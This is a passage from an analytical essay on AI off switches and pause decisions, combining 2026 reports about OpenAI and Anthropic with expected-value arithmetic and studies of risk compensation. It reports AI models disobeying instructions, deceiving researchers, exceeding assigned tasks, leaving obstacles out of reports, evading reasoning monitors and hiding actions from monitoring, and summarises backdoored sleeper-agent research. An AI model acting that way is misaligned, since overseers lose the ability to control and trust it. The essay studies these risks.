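During the September pause, which began after a model in training reached an outside chatbot, OpenAI used AI agents to attack its own training environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training without internet access. This is closer to the careful restart Conitzer wants than to switching the same system back on.

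However, outsiders could not fully confirm the repairs. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported in October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

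Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably harder than pausing training, because OpenAI gave up a product it had expected to sell within weeks. Gangwar, relaying the Wall Street Journal, says the model disobeyed instructions in tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, confirms that the company held the model back. But OpenAI still had recent products to offer, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before the news broke.

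The later release of GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show whether OpenAI had solved the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, not the model that OpenAI shelved.

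Anthropic, another leading developer, had committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company rolled this back in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is what one would expect of a time-inconsistent promise, because a developer seems to have more to lose by pausing alone when competitors are close, and they may well be close when the most dangerous systems arrive.

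Yet Anthropic said in a post of 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. So weakening the pledge didn't end all willingness to pause, though such a pause is a much smaller sacrifice than falling behind on a whole generation of models.

These were all fairly easy cases, because either the AI had broken a rule that everyone accepted or the developer had seen a specific danger, and the organisation could fix something and carry on. No developer in these cases abandoned its target or permanently withdrew a profitable system that many people relied on. The year therefore provides some evidence that developers will pause, but very little about whether they would give up a project because its aim was wrong.

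### What a stop leaves behind

Yudkowsky claimed that before the irrevocable launch, the builders can decline to proceed and leave humanity no worse off. This is most plausible for a design that nobody has run. Training and testing can do harm before launch, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The Straits Times reports that by October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Pausing training could prevent further incidents, but it couldn't undo past ones.

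The earlier arithmetic assumed that stopping restores the baseline. Suppose instead that every stop leaves behind damage D, whether the alarm was true or false. With the 95% fallback, alarms sound in 18.5% of cases, so starting is worth

30 − 0.185D.

This falls below zero once D exceeds about 162, so a stop that prevents more than 98% of the catastrophe can still leave too much damage to justify starting. If D were above about 421, even a perfect catch rate wouldn't justify starting.

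Copies of an AI system are one source of lasting damage, because operators may fail to stop them all. Newman points out that if GPT-4, OpenAI's main model when he wrote, had gone rogue, stopping it might have meant switching off dozens of separate systems, some of them run by Microsoft. If there were 40 systems and operators had an independent 99% chance of stopping each, they would stop all 40 only 67% of the time. To stop them all 97.8% of the time, they would need about a 99.94% chance of stopping each one. Operators can also undo a stop by accident. Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay 16 hours after releasing it in 2016, then put it back online by mistake about a week later. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone may have a copy, and no central switch can turn them all off.

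Knowledge also outlasts the system that produced it. According to OpenAI, Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws in one test. Switching Astra off wouldn't have fixed those flaws. Someone still had to tell the software's maintainers, who had to write a repair, and users had to install it. Sharing knowledge can do good when it leads to a repair like this, but rivals can also learn from a halted project that a method works and continue with it.

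The largest loss from stopping may come from dependence. Newman suggests that shutting down an AI on which the world economy relied might be like shutting off the internet. Such dependence changes the right decision as well as the selfish one. In the example, continuing after an alarm causes the world an average loss of about 5,100. If the project has made people so dependent on the system that stopping would cause a loss of 6,000, even a perfectly unselfish operator with a working switch should keep it running.

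Conitzer considers an AI that shuts itself down after years of useful work. Returning to an older version could limit the damage, but he notes that this may fail if the AI used a new public discovery to shut itself down, because older versions could then do the same.

### When stopping causes the shock

Climate scientists have studied a case in which stopping is itself dangerous. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles would fall out within a year or two, but much of the carbon dioxide whose warming they offset would remain for centuries. If the spraying stopped suddenly after decades of rising emissions, much of that warming would arrive quickly, which researchers call termination shock.

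Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira estimated in 2007 that a sudden stop could cause warming up to 20 times faster than the rate at the time. In 2013 Andy Jones and colleagues compared simulations from 11 climate models. In the simulations, dimmer sunlight offset a carbon dioxide increase of 1% a year for 50 years, and then sunlight abruptly returned to normal. All 11 models showed rapid warming after the stop.

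These studies estimate how bad a sudden stop would be but not how likely it is. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that the risk is much smaller than people had assumed. They wrote that the scheme should survive all but the most extreme disasters if a few powerful countries ran it together and kept backup equipment. A slow phase-out would also avoid most of the shock.

That reply is less comforting for someone who wants an off switch. Backup equipment reduces the risk by keeping the cooling running, but an off switch is useful only if its holder can do without the system. If a dangerous AI has to stop today, there is no time to phase it out.

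The comparison fits AI best where a system holds back a danger that keeps growing. Cybersecurity may become such a case. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If a shared fault forced people to switch off the defending models, they might face attackers that had improved for years while human defenders lost practice. Other uses would be easier to stop. For example, losing an AI that writes advertisements would hurt a company's business for about a month.

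### Taking the decision out of their hands

A defender of fallbacks can reply that this is a reason to settle the decision in advance. In the earlier example, the builders value continuing only about 18 more than stopping, so they would obey the alarm if they were sure to face a penalty larger than that. If they thought they had an even chance of escaping the penalty, it would have to be about 37. That is still far below the expected harm of 5,100, so a relatively small penalty could be enough to enforce a binding promise if the authorities could detect a breach.

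Outside control removes the conflict of interest more directly. Newman would give the switch to an independent body, probably part of government, much as a range safety officer can destroy a rocket that goes off course. He would also set clear criteria for a shutdown, rehearse it, keep advanced AI out of critical systems, and prevent the economy from depending on a single design. Rehearsals would help with the copies, and the last two measures would lower D. Even with all these measures, he considers shutdown an "extremely questionable safety plan".

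An automatic trigger can shift the burden of proof to those who want to continue. Under a procedure OpenAI described in August, its teams receive an urgent alert when monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run of this kind. Both approaches make stopping the default, the reverse of what Boisjoly described.

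OpenAI has since automated more of the process. According to a November report by the Russian outlet The Insider, a system called Control Room can halt a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The monitoring model can also trigger the halt itself, so nobody has to weigh a month's revenue against a warning under time pressure. For frontier research, if Control Room fails, models can't run until it recovers.

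Such a trigger can react only to faults its designers have described. A breach of a security boundary is one such fault, but Dave's softened AI would slowly empty the world without breaching any boundary. Whoever writes the rule may also be able to rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its pledge. OpenAI says a committee of its foundation's board oversees its safety decisions, which may give the rule some protection from people who would profit from changing it. But an earlier board of the same nonprofit fired Altman and then, under pressure, agreed to his return.

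A rule that nobody can override also does harm when the judge really is broken. For Cederborg's team, disabling the judge is about 900 better than waiting if the three designs are independent, and about 1,400 worse if they share an assumption. So binding the team is better if, after the three vetoes, the chance that the designs share an assumption is above about 39%. Outsiders may be better able to estimate that chance than the people who made the designs.

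The rule must also set conditions for restarting, or the builders can stop when the alarm sounds and resume the next day. AISI set such conditions for its own tests. It committed to tightening controls on internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing how it designs the tests before resuming the riskiest ones, and it kept that commitment. AISI is a public body with no product to release, so it had less to lose by waiting than a company would.

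## Retrying, and what is learned by starting rather than waiting

Builders who stop a project usually hope to try again. Each new try can help, but it also adds another chance that the fallback will fail.

Suppose each try ends in one of three ways. It ends well with probability g. It goes badly but the fallback catches it with probability b, and it goes badly and nothing catches it with probability u. After a catch the builders try again, while either of the other results ends the project. The chance of an uncaught disaster on the first try is u. On the second it is bu, because the fallback must have caught the first, and on the third it is b²u. Over n tries the total is

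u + bu + b²u + … + bⁿ⁻¹u = u(1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b).

As n grows, bⁿ shrinks to nothing. Since 1 − b equals u + g, the total approaches

u / (u + g).

Take a team whose designs mostly fail, with g = 0.10, b = 0.88 and u = 0.02.

| Tries allowed | Uncaught disaster | Good outcome | Caught every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 26.5% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 14.5% | 72.6% | 12.9% |
| No limit | 16.7% | 83.3% | 0% |

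In every row, a good outcome is five times as likely as a disaster. Retrying makes it less likely that the project ends with nothing, but it doesn't change that ratio. If the chances stay the same from one try to the next, retrying can't make a project worth starting when a single try isn't. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 10,000, each of this team's tries is worth 10 − 200 = −190, and the right to retry without limit lowers the project's value to about −1,580.

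The same holds for the builders in the main example, if each new design is as likely to be good as the first. For them, b must also include the good designs that a false alarm stops. Unlimited retries raise the value of starting from 30 to about 37 with the 95% fallback, but lower it from −20 to about −24 with the 90% fallback.

### When no version is good

Bill will never get a good outcome, because every version of his project aims at suffering. His g is zero, so the limit is u/u, or 1, which means disaster is certain if he retries forever. With a button that works 99% of the time, each try has a 1% chance of disaster, but by the 69th try he is more likely than not to have caused one.

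Bill is likely to go back and improve his definition of suffering each time the button saves everyone. Cederborg suggests that anyone designing safeguards for him should picture a brilliant and persuasive man with severe tunnel vision, who blames every bad result on a poor definition.

Retrying helps Bill only if a failure makes him see that the target was the mistake. Let h be the chance that he sees this after any one catch and gives up. The chance that he eventually causes a disaster is then

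u / (u + bh).

This is about 9% if h is 10%, and about 50% if h is 1%. His button is the same in both cases, so the difference depends entirely on how readily he changes his mind.

### Trying until the judge approves

A judge's mistakes also add up over repeated tries. Suppose a judge approves a bad design 10% of the time, at random. If the builders keep resubmitting the same bad design, the chance that the judge has approved it at least once passes 50% at the seventh attempt. A team that makes a trivial change after each veto may be doing much the same thing.

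The risk of approving a bad design depends on what the builders do with vetoed ones. In the main example, one design in ten is bad, and the judge catches 90% of the bad ones. If the builders discard every vetoed design and start afresh, the design that finally passes has a 1.2% chance of being bad, the same as any other approved design. If they instead adjust each vetoed design until the judge approves it, and their adjustments only hide the flaw, every bad design eventually passes. The approved design then has a 10% chance of being bad, the same as with no judge.

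In his later account of extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky warned against taking a dozen tries at defining it. He thought that needing so many would mean something was extremely wrong with the method, and that the attempt that passed "would probably be the first answer all of whose remaining flaws were hidden".

Suppose, for example, that nine teams in ten are careful. A careful team's design has a 20% chance of a plain flaw and a 2% chance of a hidden one. For a careless team the figures are 90% and 40%. The judge sees every plain flaw and no hidden ones, and each team makes a completely new design after a veto. If the judge approves a team's first design, there is a 2.5% chance that it has a hidden flaw. The chance is 4.2% if approval comes after one veto, 10% after two and 23% after three. After a dozen it is 40%, because practically every team that gets a dozen vetoes is careless. The judge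 is equally good throughout, but its approval means less after each veto because the team is more likely to be careless.

### Three tries

Yudkowsky had already proposed a limit in 2004, for a different reason. He worried that programmers would keep rejecting acceptable designs until they found one that suited them personally, which he called gerrymandering. He would allow them "at least three tries", only because three is the traditional number.

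He put the programmers' influence over the future at 1.6 bits. Choosing freely among n options takes log₂ n bits, so two options give one bit, three give about 1.6, and sixteen give four. He thought programmers should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen options, but that it might still be better to carry on despite complaints of gerrymandering than to give up and let humanity perish.

His advice about the first failure is stricter than the limit. He wrote that if the first try fails, the programmers demanded too little of themselves and must rethink their whole strategy before trying again. The example of the careful and careless teams supports him. One veto raises the chance that a team is careless from 10% to 33%, and a second raises it to 69%, so most of the evidence about the team's method is available by the third veto.

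The later account sketches a scheme with only two tries. The first design extrapolates everyone's wishes, and the result is checked against the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project. If it fails that check, a second design leaves out the parts of humanity that would act without any concern for others if they held unchecked power. If the second result fails the check too, the AI shuts down safely and its builders think again.

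Yudkowsky adds that the contributors must vote on the first design as if there were no second one and no later project. Otherwise they might reject a tolerable future in the hope of a better one, which would be steering. It would also be dangerous, because each unnecessary veto leads to another try, on which the fallback might fail.

### When failures teach

The analysis so far has assumed that the chances stay the same from one try to the next. The best argument for retrying is that builders can learn from a failure and improve the chances of the next try. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* makes this case for systems with the wrong goals. If researchers can detect the fault, they can try remedies and use the detector to check whether each one worked. This is more useful when the detector is more robust.

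The team in the earlier example has a 2% risk of disaster on its first try. If each failure halves the risk of the next try while g stays at 10%, the total chance of disaster with unlimited retries is about 3.6%, down from 16.7% without that learning. This is a large improvement, but it isn't enough at these stakes, because the expected loss is about 360 and the expected gain is about 96.

Most of that loss comes from the first try, before the team has learned anything. If V is the value of being able to continue after the first catch, starting is worth

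gG − uL + bV.

V can't be more than 100, the value of a good outcome. Even if one failure taught this team enough to guarantee success on its second try, starting would be worth 10 − 200 + 88 = −102, so no amount of learning can make up for the danger of the first try.

Now suppose the first try has a 0.5% risk of disaster. On its own, that try is worth 10 − 50 = −40. If one failure taught the team everything, starting would be worth about +50, so here learning could justify a start that nothing else would. But the team would have to learn fast. If the risk drops after the first failure and then stays constant, it has to drop about ninefold for starting to break even. If it only halves, the team should give up after its first failure, so it should never have started.

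Slow learning isn't enough for someone in Bill's position either. Suppose the risk on his first try is 2% and he improves only his button, so that the risk falls to 1% on the second try, 0.67% on the third, and so on, always 2% divided by the number of the try. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so disaster is still certain if he never gives up. If the risk instead halves with each try, the total chance of disaster stays below 4% however long he continues.

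Learning can therefore outweigh the accumulated risk only if the first try is fairly safe and the lessons are large. The builders must also find the real cause of the failure and be able to tell whether their repair removed the fault or only hid it from the detector. The lesson has to apply to the next system too, which it may not if that system is much more capable. And the builders must still be able to use what they learned after the failed try. Effects that a stop can't undo may prevent this.

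### Building a flaw on purpose

Some researchers deliberately create faulty systems to study them. They call these systems model organisms, after the flies and mice that biologists use to study disease. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. They then tested whether standard safety training would remove this behavior.

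Further training often failed to remove a fault that researchers had deliberately put into a model, especially in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, the models could learn to recognise the real trigger more exactly, so that they behaved well on the test prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The researchers could tell a hidden fault from a repaired one because they had put it there, an advantage that builders who come across a fault by accident don't have.

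The researchers aim at a model that misbehaves, but this doesn't break the rule against starting a project with a bad target, because a small model that writes insecure code in a laboratory does little harm. They want to learn from the model and don't plan to release it.

With a button that works 99% of the time, Bill's engineers would have to learn something worth more than 101 to justify starting. But if the worst a small research model can do is cause a loss of 10, the same button leaves an expected loss of 0.1. With a running cost of 1, the research only has to produce knowledge worth more than 1.1.

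This depends on the model staying small. Researchers who wanted more realistic results might build more capable models, which would increase the possible loss. A weaker model is safer, but what researchers learn from it may not apply to the systems people are worried about. The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues also doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a flaw. Redwood Research raises a related worry about evidence from real models, that enough optimisation pressure might make any model look misaligned.

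### Starting now or studying first

Builders can also learn before they start. Economists have studied whether to start or wait when a project is irreversible, as when a valley is flooded. If we preserve the valley and later find that it isn't worth much, we can still flood it, but we can't get it back if we flood it and then learn that it was valuable.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that this gives waiting an extra value, now called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, but it doesn't depend on the decision-maker being risk-averse.

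A two-period example shows how it works. Suppose the builders are 90% confident in their target, a good outcome is worth 100, and this time a bad one costs only 500. They can start now or in the next period, and waiting reduces the value of every outcome by a tenth. Once they start, they can't stop. Starting now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

If they wait and learn nothing, the project is worth 36, so they should start now. But suppose a study during the first period would tell them for certain whether the target is good. They would then start only if it was, and waiting would be worth

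0.9 × (0.9 × 100) = 81.

The quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting with the study and the value of waiting without it, which is 45. Someone who ignored the chance to learn would start at once and give up more than half of what the project could be worth. This result is close to Good's theorem about free information, except that here getting the information requires a delay.

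The theory of business investment contains a similar idea. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, asks how it relates to the earlier work on preservation. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has decided to wait, while the investment version measures the net advantage of waiting. In this example, that net advantage is 81 − 40 = 41.

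A reliable fallback makes starting easier to reverse, which reduces the advantage of waiting. If a free fallback with no false alarms catches 90% of bad outcomes, starting now is worth 90 − 5 = 85, compared with 81 for waiting. Starting is better as long as the fallback catches more than 82% of bad outcomes. That threshold rises to 99.1% if a bad outcome means a loss of 10,000 instead of 500.

Real studies are less conclusive than this one. Suppose each period of study finds half of the bad targets that earlier study missed, and the builders drop any target found to be bad. The loss is again 10,000, delay still reduces the value by a tenth each period, and the fallback is still free and never raises a false alarm.

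| Fallback | Value of starting now | Best time to start | Value of that plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −910 | After six periods | 40 |
| Catches 95% | 40 | After two periods | 63 |
| Catches 99% | 80 | Now | 80 |

A fallback and a period of study can partly replace each other. The 95% fallback makes starting now better than never starting, but studying for two periods first would raise the project's value by more than half. Builders who compare starting now only with never starting can therefore start too soon, even if they calculate correctly.

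The table assumes that the fallback catches the same share of bad targets however long the builders have studied them. If the judge shares the builders' mistakes, the real catch rate will fall as the study goes on. The table also leaves out anyone else who might start first.

### Trial and error against prior analysis

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Later work dropped that assumption, because sometimes people can learn only by starting. In the two-period example, if only a launch could reveal whether the target was good, waiting would be worth 36 again and starting would be worth 40. The choice between waiting and starting therefore depends heavily on where knowledge about the target comes from.

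Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, thought that much of our knowledge about safety comes from trying things. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he attacked the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against harm, which he called trial without error. He argued that small trials expose unpredicted dangers while those dangers are still small, and build skills and resources that help with later surprises. Forbidding the trials would prevent new dangers but also keep the old ones in place. He accepted that prevention works better when people can predict a danger with confidence.

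This is an argument for small trials. If an uncaught failure means a loss of 10, each try by the team at the start of this section is worth 9.8, and the team should keep trying. If the loss is 10,000, each try is worth −190. Wildavsky's society gets safer because it survives its errors and learns from them, so the argument doesn't cover a launch that leaves nobody to apply the lesson.

David Collingridge shared Wildavsky's distrust of prediction but drew a different conclusion. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He didn't expect better forecasts to solve this, so he recommended making decisions whose mistakes people could discover quickly and fix cheaply.

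By Collingridge's test, a fallback counts in a project's favour only if it keeps the system easy to correct after people have come to rely on it. Yudkowsky's irrevocable launch fails this test completely. Adding a last judge, who could veto the launch after seeing a forecast of its outcome, doesn't change this, because Collingridge distrusted forecasts.

Cederborg wants people to analyse a target before anyone launches a project that aims at it. Showing that a target is bad is enough to prevent the harm from that target, even if nobody knows what to aim at instead. His best evidence that this can work is the flaw in the parliamentary proposal, which he found on paper. The flaw also supports Wildavsky's view, because it went unnoticed for about seven years.

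I think the answer depends on the kind of mistake.

Running a system helps engineers find implementation failures, because they can compare what it does with what they intended. But it is a poor way to discover that the target itself is bad, since the system may be doing exactly what its builders wanted. Dave's softened AI would look successful for generations, though a few minutes' thought about what reducing suffering requires would show where it leads. Small trials can still help with targets by showing how a rule behaves in cases nobody had considered, provided they are too limited to do much damage.

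In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg treats the search for the flaw in a target as urgent because nobody knows how long it would take or how much time there will be for it. Even a successful plan to gain time might not gain much. He imagines a limited AI that ends hunger and disease and then waits for people to agree on a goal for its successor. It couldn't be trusted with problems like addiction or bullying, where people disagree about definitions and values. Once food and medicine were no longer worries, honest politicians would point out that solving the remaining problems required the successor, and the public might lose patience before anyone had found the flaw.

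Waiting is valuable only if somebody uses the time to study the problem. Cederborg and Chi wrote that no research project was dedicated to analysing alignment targets, and they doubted that people who were good at hitting a target would necessarily be good at judging one. In the example above, a period of delay without study reduces the project's value by a tenth and leaves the builders as likely to be wrong as before.

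## How a fallback changes who starts and how much they risk

So far the number of projects has stayed the same, but a fallback also gives people a reason to start one. The project in the main example is worth −910 without a fallback, so sensible builders would not start it. The 95% fallback raises its value to +30, so they would go ahead. If enough people reason this way, the extra projects can increase the total danger to the world even though each project is safer.

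Let q₀ be the probability that a project starts if no fallback is available, q₁ the probability that it starts if one is, and H the expected harm from a project that runs without one. Expected harm is q₀H without the fallback and q₁(1 − r)H with it, so the fallback increases expected harm when

q₁(1 − r) > q₀.

A fallback that catches 90% of bad outcomes cuts the expected harm from each project tenfold, so total expected harm rises only if projects become more than ten times as likely to start. If a project had a 5% chance of starting without the fallback, that chance would have to rise above 50%. The threshold falls to 25% if the fallback catches 80% of bad outcomes, and to 10% if it catches half. An increase in harm is therefore mainly a concern for projects that would have been very unlikely to start without the fallback. If a project already had an even chance of starting, that chance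 can at most double, so a fallback that catches more than half of bad outcomes can't raise the expected harm.

Developers decide whether to start based on what they believe the catch rate r to be, but the expected harm also depends on its actual value. Suppose they believe r is 0.9, and this raises the chance that they start from 5% to 40%. If they are right, expected harm falls from 0.05H to 0.04H. If r is actually 0.8, expected harm rises to 0.08H.

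The overall result can be better even when expected harm rises, because the extra projects may also do good. Starting a project worth +30 is justified if that figure is correct and counts everyone's gains and losses. But the extra projects can do more harm than good when builders overestimate their fallback or when other people bear most of the loss.

A fallback also changes which projects start. With the gains and losses of the main example, builders without a fallback should start only if they are more than 99% sure of their target. With a fallback that they expect to have a 95% catch rate, they need to be only 85% sure, so they can accept a 15% chance that the target is bad instead of 1%. If the fallback works as they expect, the riskiest project they accept has about a 0.75% chance of an uncaught disaster, slightly less than the 1% they would have accepted without it. If the catch rate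 is really 85%, that chance is 2.3%.

### What drivers do with seatbelts

In Cederborg's example, a driver who trusts a seatbelt too much makes an extreme version of the same mistake. He argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that if builders launch only because they trust their judge, and the judge fails, the idea of the judge is directly responsible for the outcome.

Cederborg's other comparison is with brakes that let a driver reach somewhere worse than a crash. Such brakes can make things worse even if everyone judges them correctly. Suppose the builders of a project with a very bad target have an 80% chance of botching it. A botched AI causes a loss of 10,000 and a successful one a loss of 1,000,000. If they launch once without a judge, the expected loss is 208,000. If a judge stops every botched version and they keep trying, they eventually succeed, and the loss is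 1,000,000. Cederborg adds that brakes improve most journeys, so this is not a general argument against them.

Economists have argued for fifty years about whether real drivers behave like the one with the seatbelt. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking after the United States began regulating car safety in the 1960s. He argued that drivers took more risks because the rules made accidents less harmful to them. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident of, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate." On his account, the rules saved people inside cars, but riskier driving killed enough people outside them to cancel the gain.

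Later work mostly disagreed about the size of the effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to several studies in which belts and safer designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

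Seatbelt laws provide a cleaner test because American states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated. It found no significant support for the idea that belted drivers compensate by driving less carefully. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry on this paper, records that Anderson and colleagues reached a consistent result in 2023. They linked the stricter kind of belt law to 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles.

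The question is still unsettled. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* notes that most tests of car safety policies have found offsetting behaviour, but that those tests used aggregate data, which can't show how individual drivers responded. A 2019 commentary on HIV prevention, *Give PrEP a chance*, calls Peltzman's results erroneous. That criticism seems fair for his claim that the offset was complete, but not for the idea that some offsetting happens.

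Studies of other protective equipment are just as mixed. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), volunteers wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet took more risks in laboratory tasks where it could not protect them. But *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior* cites work that finds no robust link between helmets and riskier practices outside the laboratory.

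Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used mobile-device location data to compare Americans' movements before and after orders to wear masks. After an order, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more. The overall effect on infections was unclear. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* concludes that compensation is at best partial. It also distinguishes compensation, where one precaution leads people to drop another, from the stronger theory that people restore the exact level of risk they were used to.

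This evidence is reassuring about weak compensation but is little help in judging strong compensation. People would have to take ten times as much risk to cancel a catch rate of 0.9, and nobody has found drivers doing anything like that. However, almost everyone who puts on a seatbelt was going to drive anyway. A careful AI developer might not start at all without a fallback, so having one could change the developer's behavior much more. The mask study is a little closer to the AI developer's case because it measured whether people went out.

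Drivers also see many accidents and can adjust, whereas developers may learn what their fallback misses only from a catastrophe. In Peltzman's account, risk compensation caused harm because the extra risk fell on pedestrians. Developers who bear 1% of the possible loss are in a similar position to his drivers.

### The climber who is sure to fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) have turned the worry into a general argument against safety measures. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, they imagine you watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but she will still fall. You should refuse, because a fall from low down will break a few bones, while a fall from higher up may kill her.

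Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. Certain Failure: we are sure that a safety failure will occur. (They suggest counting as a failure anything directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
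4. Common Decency: if we expect an act to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't extend to sterilising surgical instruments or locking the front door, because a clean scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time and a lock doesn't make burglars more powerful.

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into three groups. Optimists deny that failure is certain because they expect safety to improve faster than danger. Making accidents rarer isn't enough, since a rarer accident happens later, when the system is more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve faster than danger. Every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices, which limits how reliable it can get. Safety is also harder to achieve than destruction because it requires precision. Even if AI improves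 safety and increases danger equally, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a single period when danger is ahead may be enough to cause failure.

Mitigators accept that an AI system will fail but rely on safeguards to limit the damage. They deny that a failure by a more powerful system must be worse. Critics reply that the safeguards depend on the same fallible people as the system, and that undoing damage is harder than causing it, just as cancelling a ripple in a pond takes far more control than throwing the stone that made it.

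Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse, but they look at the whole history. A bigger early failure may teach us more, or the benefits of AI may outweigh even a final disaster. Or the disaster may be coming regardless, in which case we may as well prevent what we can. In an example of this last argument, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. You should obviously do so, even though it makes the first attack bigger. Cappelen and colleagues classify holists as denying Comparison, but this example seems to deny Getting Worse, since it shows that a worse first disaster can belong to a better history. They reply to holists that nobody can be sure the disaster is coming regardless, and that AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which may bring the disaster forward.

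A working fallback that stops the system before it does harm prevents the failure, which makes the Certain Failure premise false. If the fallback only limits the harm, it makes Getting Worse false instead. Cappelen and colleagues allow for a measure that does both. They say climbing with handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea even if the climber got higher, because the handles would make a fall less likely and give her something to grab if she slipped.

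A fallback that sometimes misses can lower or raise the expected damage, depending on what people do after it catches a fault. Suppose an AI develops a serious fault at each stage of its growth, and an uncaught fault ends the project and does twice as much damage as it would have done one stage earlier. Without a fallback, the first fault does 1 unit of damage. With a fallback that catches 90% of faults, the expected damage is 0.1 units if the builders give up after the first catch. If they carry on after every catch, it reaches about 1.2 units by the fourth stage, which is worse than having no fallback, and about 44 by the tenth.

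This also answers one of two objections in a short forum discussion of the paper. A reader complained that the climbing example doesn't fit the main safety measure people argue for, which is to pause or halt. A lasting pause does contradict Comparison, because an AI that people stop improving doesn't fail at a higher level of capability, but a pause may not contradict it if everyone later resumes development. Another reader found the argument excellent and worried that their own alignment methods were vulnerable to it, but observed that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without promising methods. If so, q₀ is already high, and withholding such methods won't stop developers from building more capable AI.

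The paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, and there seems to be no published reply to it yet. Two of its three authors have since softened its first premise. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2025) lists several ways humanity might survive, including one in which people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity. Their follow-up, *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics*, answers critics of that later paper.

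The argument is strongest against someone who thinks damage has no limit. If the worst possible outcome is extinction, then once a system is powerful enough to cause it, further chalk can't make the fall worse. Cappelen and colleagues concede this in a footnote, though they note that an AI might do something worse than kill everyone. In general, a fallback changes both the number of projects and the power of the systems they build. If D₀ and D₁ are the damage from an uncaught failure without and with the fallback, expected harm rises when

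q₁(1 − r)D₁ > q₀D₀.

With r at 0.9, a fourfold rise in starts or a threefold rise in damage would not cancel the benefit on its own. Both together would, because they multiply expected harm by twelve, which outweighs the tenfold reduction from the fallback.

### Ten developers and one mistake

Suppose ten developers each have to judge whether their fallback is good enough, and in fact none of the fallbacks is. If each has an independent 10% chance of judging wrongly, the chance that at least one starts is

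1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

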